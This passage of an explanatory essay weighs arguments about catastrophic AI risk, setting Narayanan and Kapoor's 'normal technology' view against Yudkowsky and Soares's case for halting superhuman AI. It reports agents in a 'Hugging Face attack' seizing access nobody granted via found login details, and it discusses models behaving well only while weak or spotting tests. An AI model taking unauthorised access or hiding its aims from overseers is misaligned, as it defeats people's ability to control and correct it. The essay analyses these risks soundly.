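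Many of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI, as Kitson concedes, and Mazur's finding about warnings that began with ordinary scientific research gives some reason to take them more seriously. But such warnings can also serve as advertising, so they are more persuasive when the speaker gives up something to make them, such as a job or a product launch. People with inside knowledge can also be wrong. Szilard and Berg both raised alarms about their own fields, and Szilard was right that a bomb could be built, but the bacteria Berg worried about mostly turned out not to be dangerous.

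Finally, AI is a general technology, so a ban would affect most of the economy, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria would take almost nothing away from anyone. This counts against copying the treaties on particular weapons. It favours regulating something that only the most capable systems need, such as enormous amounts of computing power, for as long as only they need it. It also favours general preparation, since good security and honest incident reports help no matter which use of AI goes wrong.

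### What is still speculative

The agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and many of their runs ended within days. People who fear extinction worry about systems that would pursue their own aims for much longer and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. Nobody has observed such a system, or seen AI research accelerate so much that people could no longer follow it. Nobody knows whether today's safety methods would work on a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

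Experiments can't fully close this gap. A researcher can test a method on the best available model but has to extrapolate to the next one. That extrapolation could fail if, as Bostrom worried, a machine behaves well only while it is weak.

But some of the disagreement should narrow with time. According to Wiblin, Cotra has noticed that people's views on AI risk depend strongly on how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology, and that experts' estimates of its impact differ by a factor of 1,000. Later evidence can show whose estimates were closer, even if it doesn't settle the question of control.

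### Normal technology, or no second try?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the history of ordinary technologies is a good guide to AI. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods.

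Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially slow to rely on AI where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to find its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and stronger defences, and oppose drastic limits on who may have AI, partly because these would concentrate power.

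Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw on less comforting precedents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually cannot repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and an attacker can compromise a computer system through one overlooked flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would combine all these difficulties. They argue that engineers can practise on weaker systems, but that the first system able to kill everyone would be the first real test of their methods, and if those methods failed, nobody would survive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

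Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about every historical case and still disagree about whether an AI system can gain great power that people have not chosen to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system's power depends on how people deploy it, so people can extend that power gradually and correct mistakes along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent system would take the power it needed, perhaps before its makers had released it. The history of electricity is reassuring only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, because gradual adoption gave people time to make electricity safe.

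The Hugging Face attack counts partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers' caution could not have protected Hugging Face. The agents also took access that nobody had given them. But they got it through ordinary weaknesses that engineers know how to fix, including a software store that did not keep its users apart and login details that an agent found. Engineers also got a second try after the attack.

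Alexander's question about what would change one's mind is useful to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor should worry more if fixes that work on one generation of models keep failing on the next, or if AI agents get into a company's computers and its staff cannot remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less if safety methods developed on weak models keep working on much stronger ones, even when the models do not detect that they are being tested. They could reply that all such successes would come from systems too weak to overpower humanity, and no safe experiment would answer that objection.
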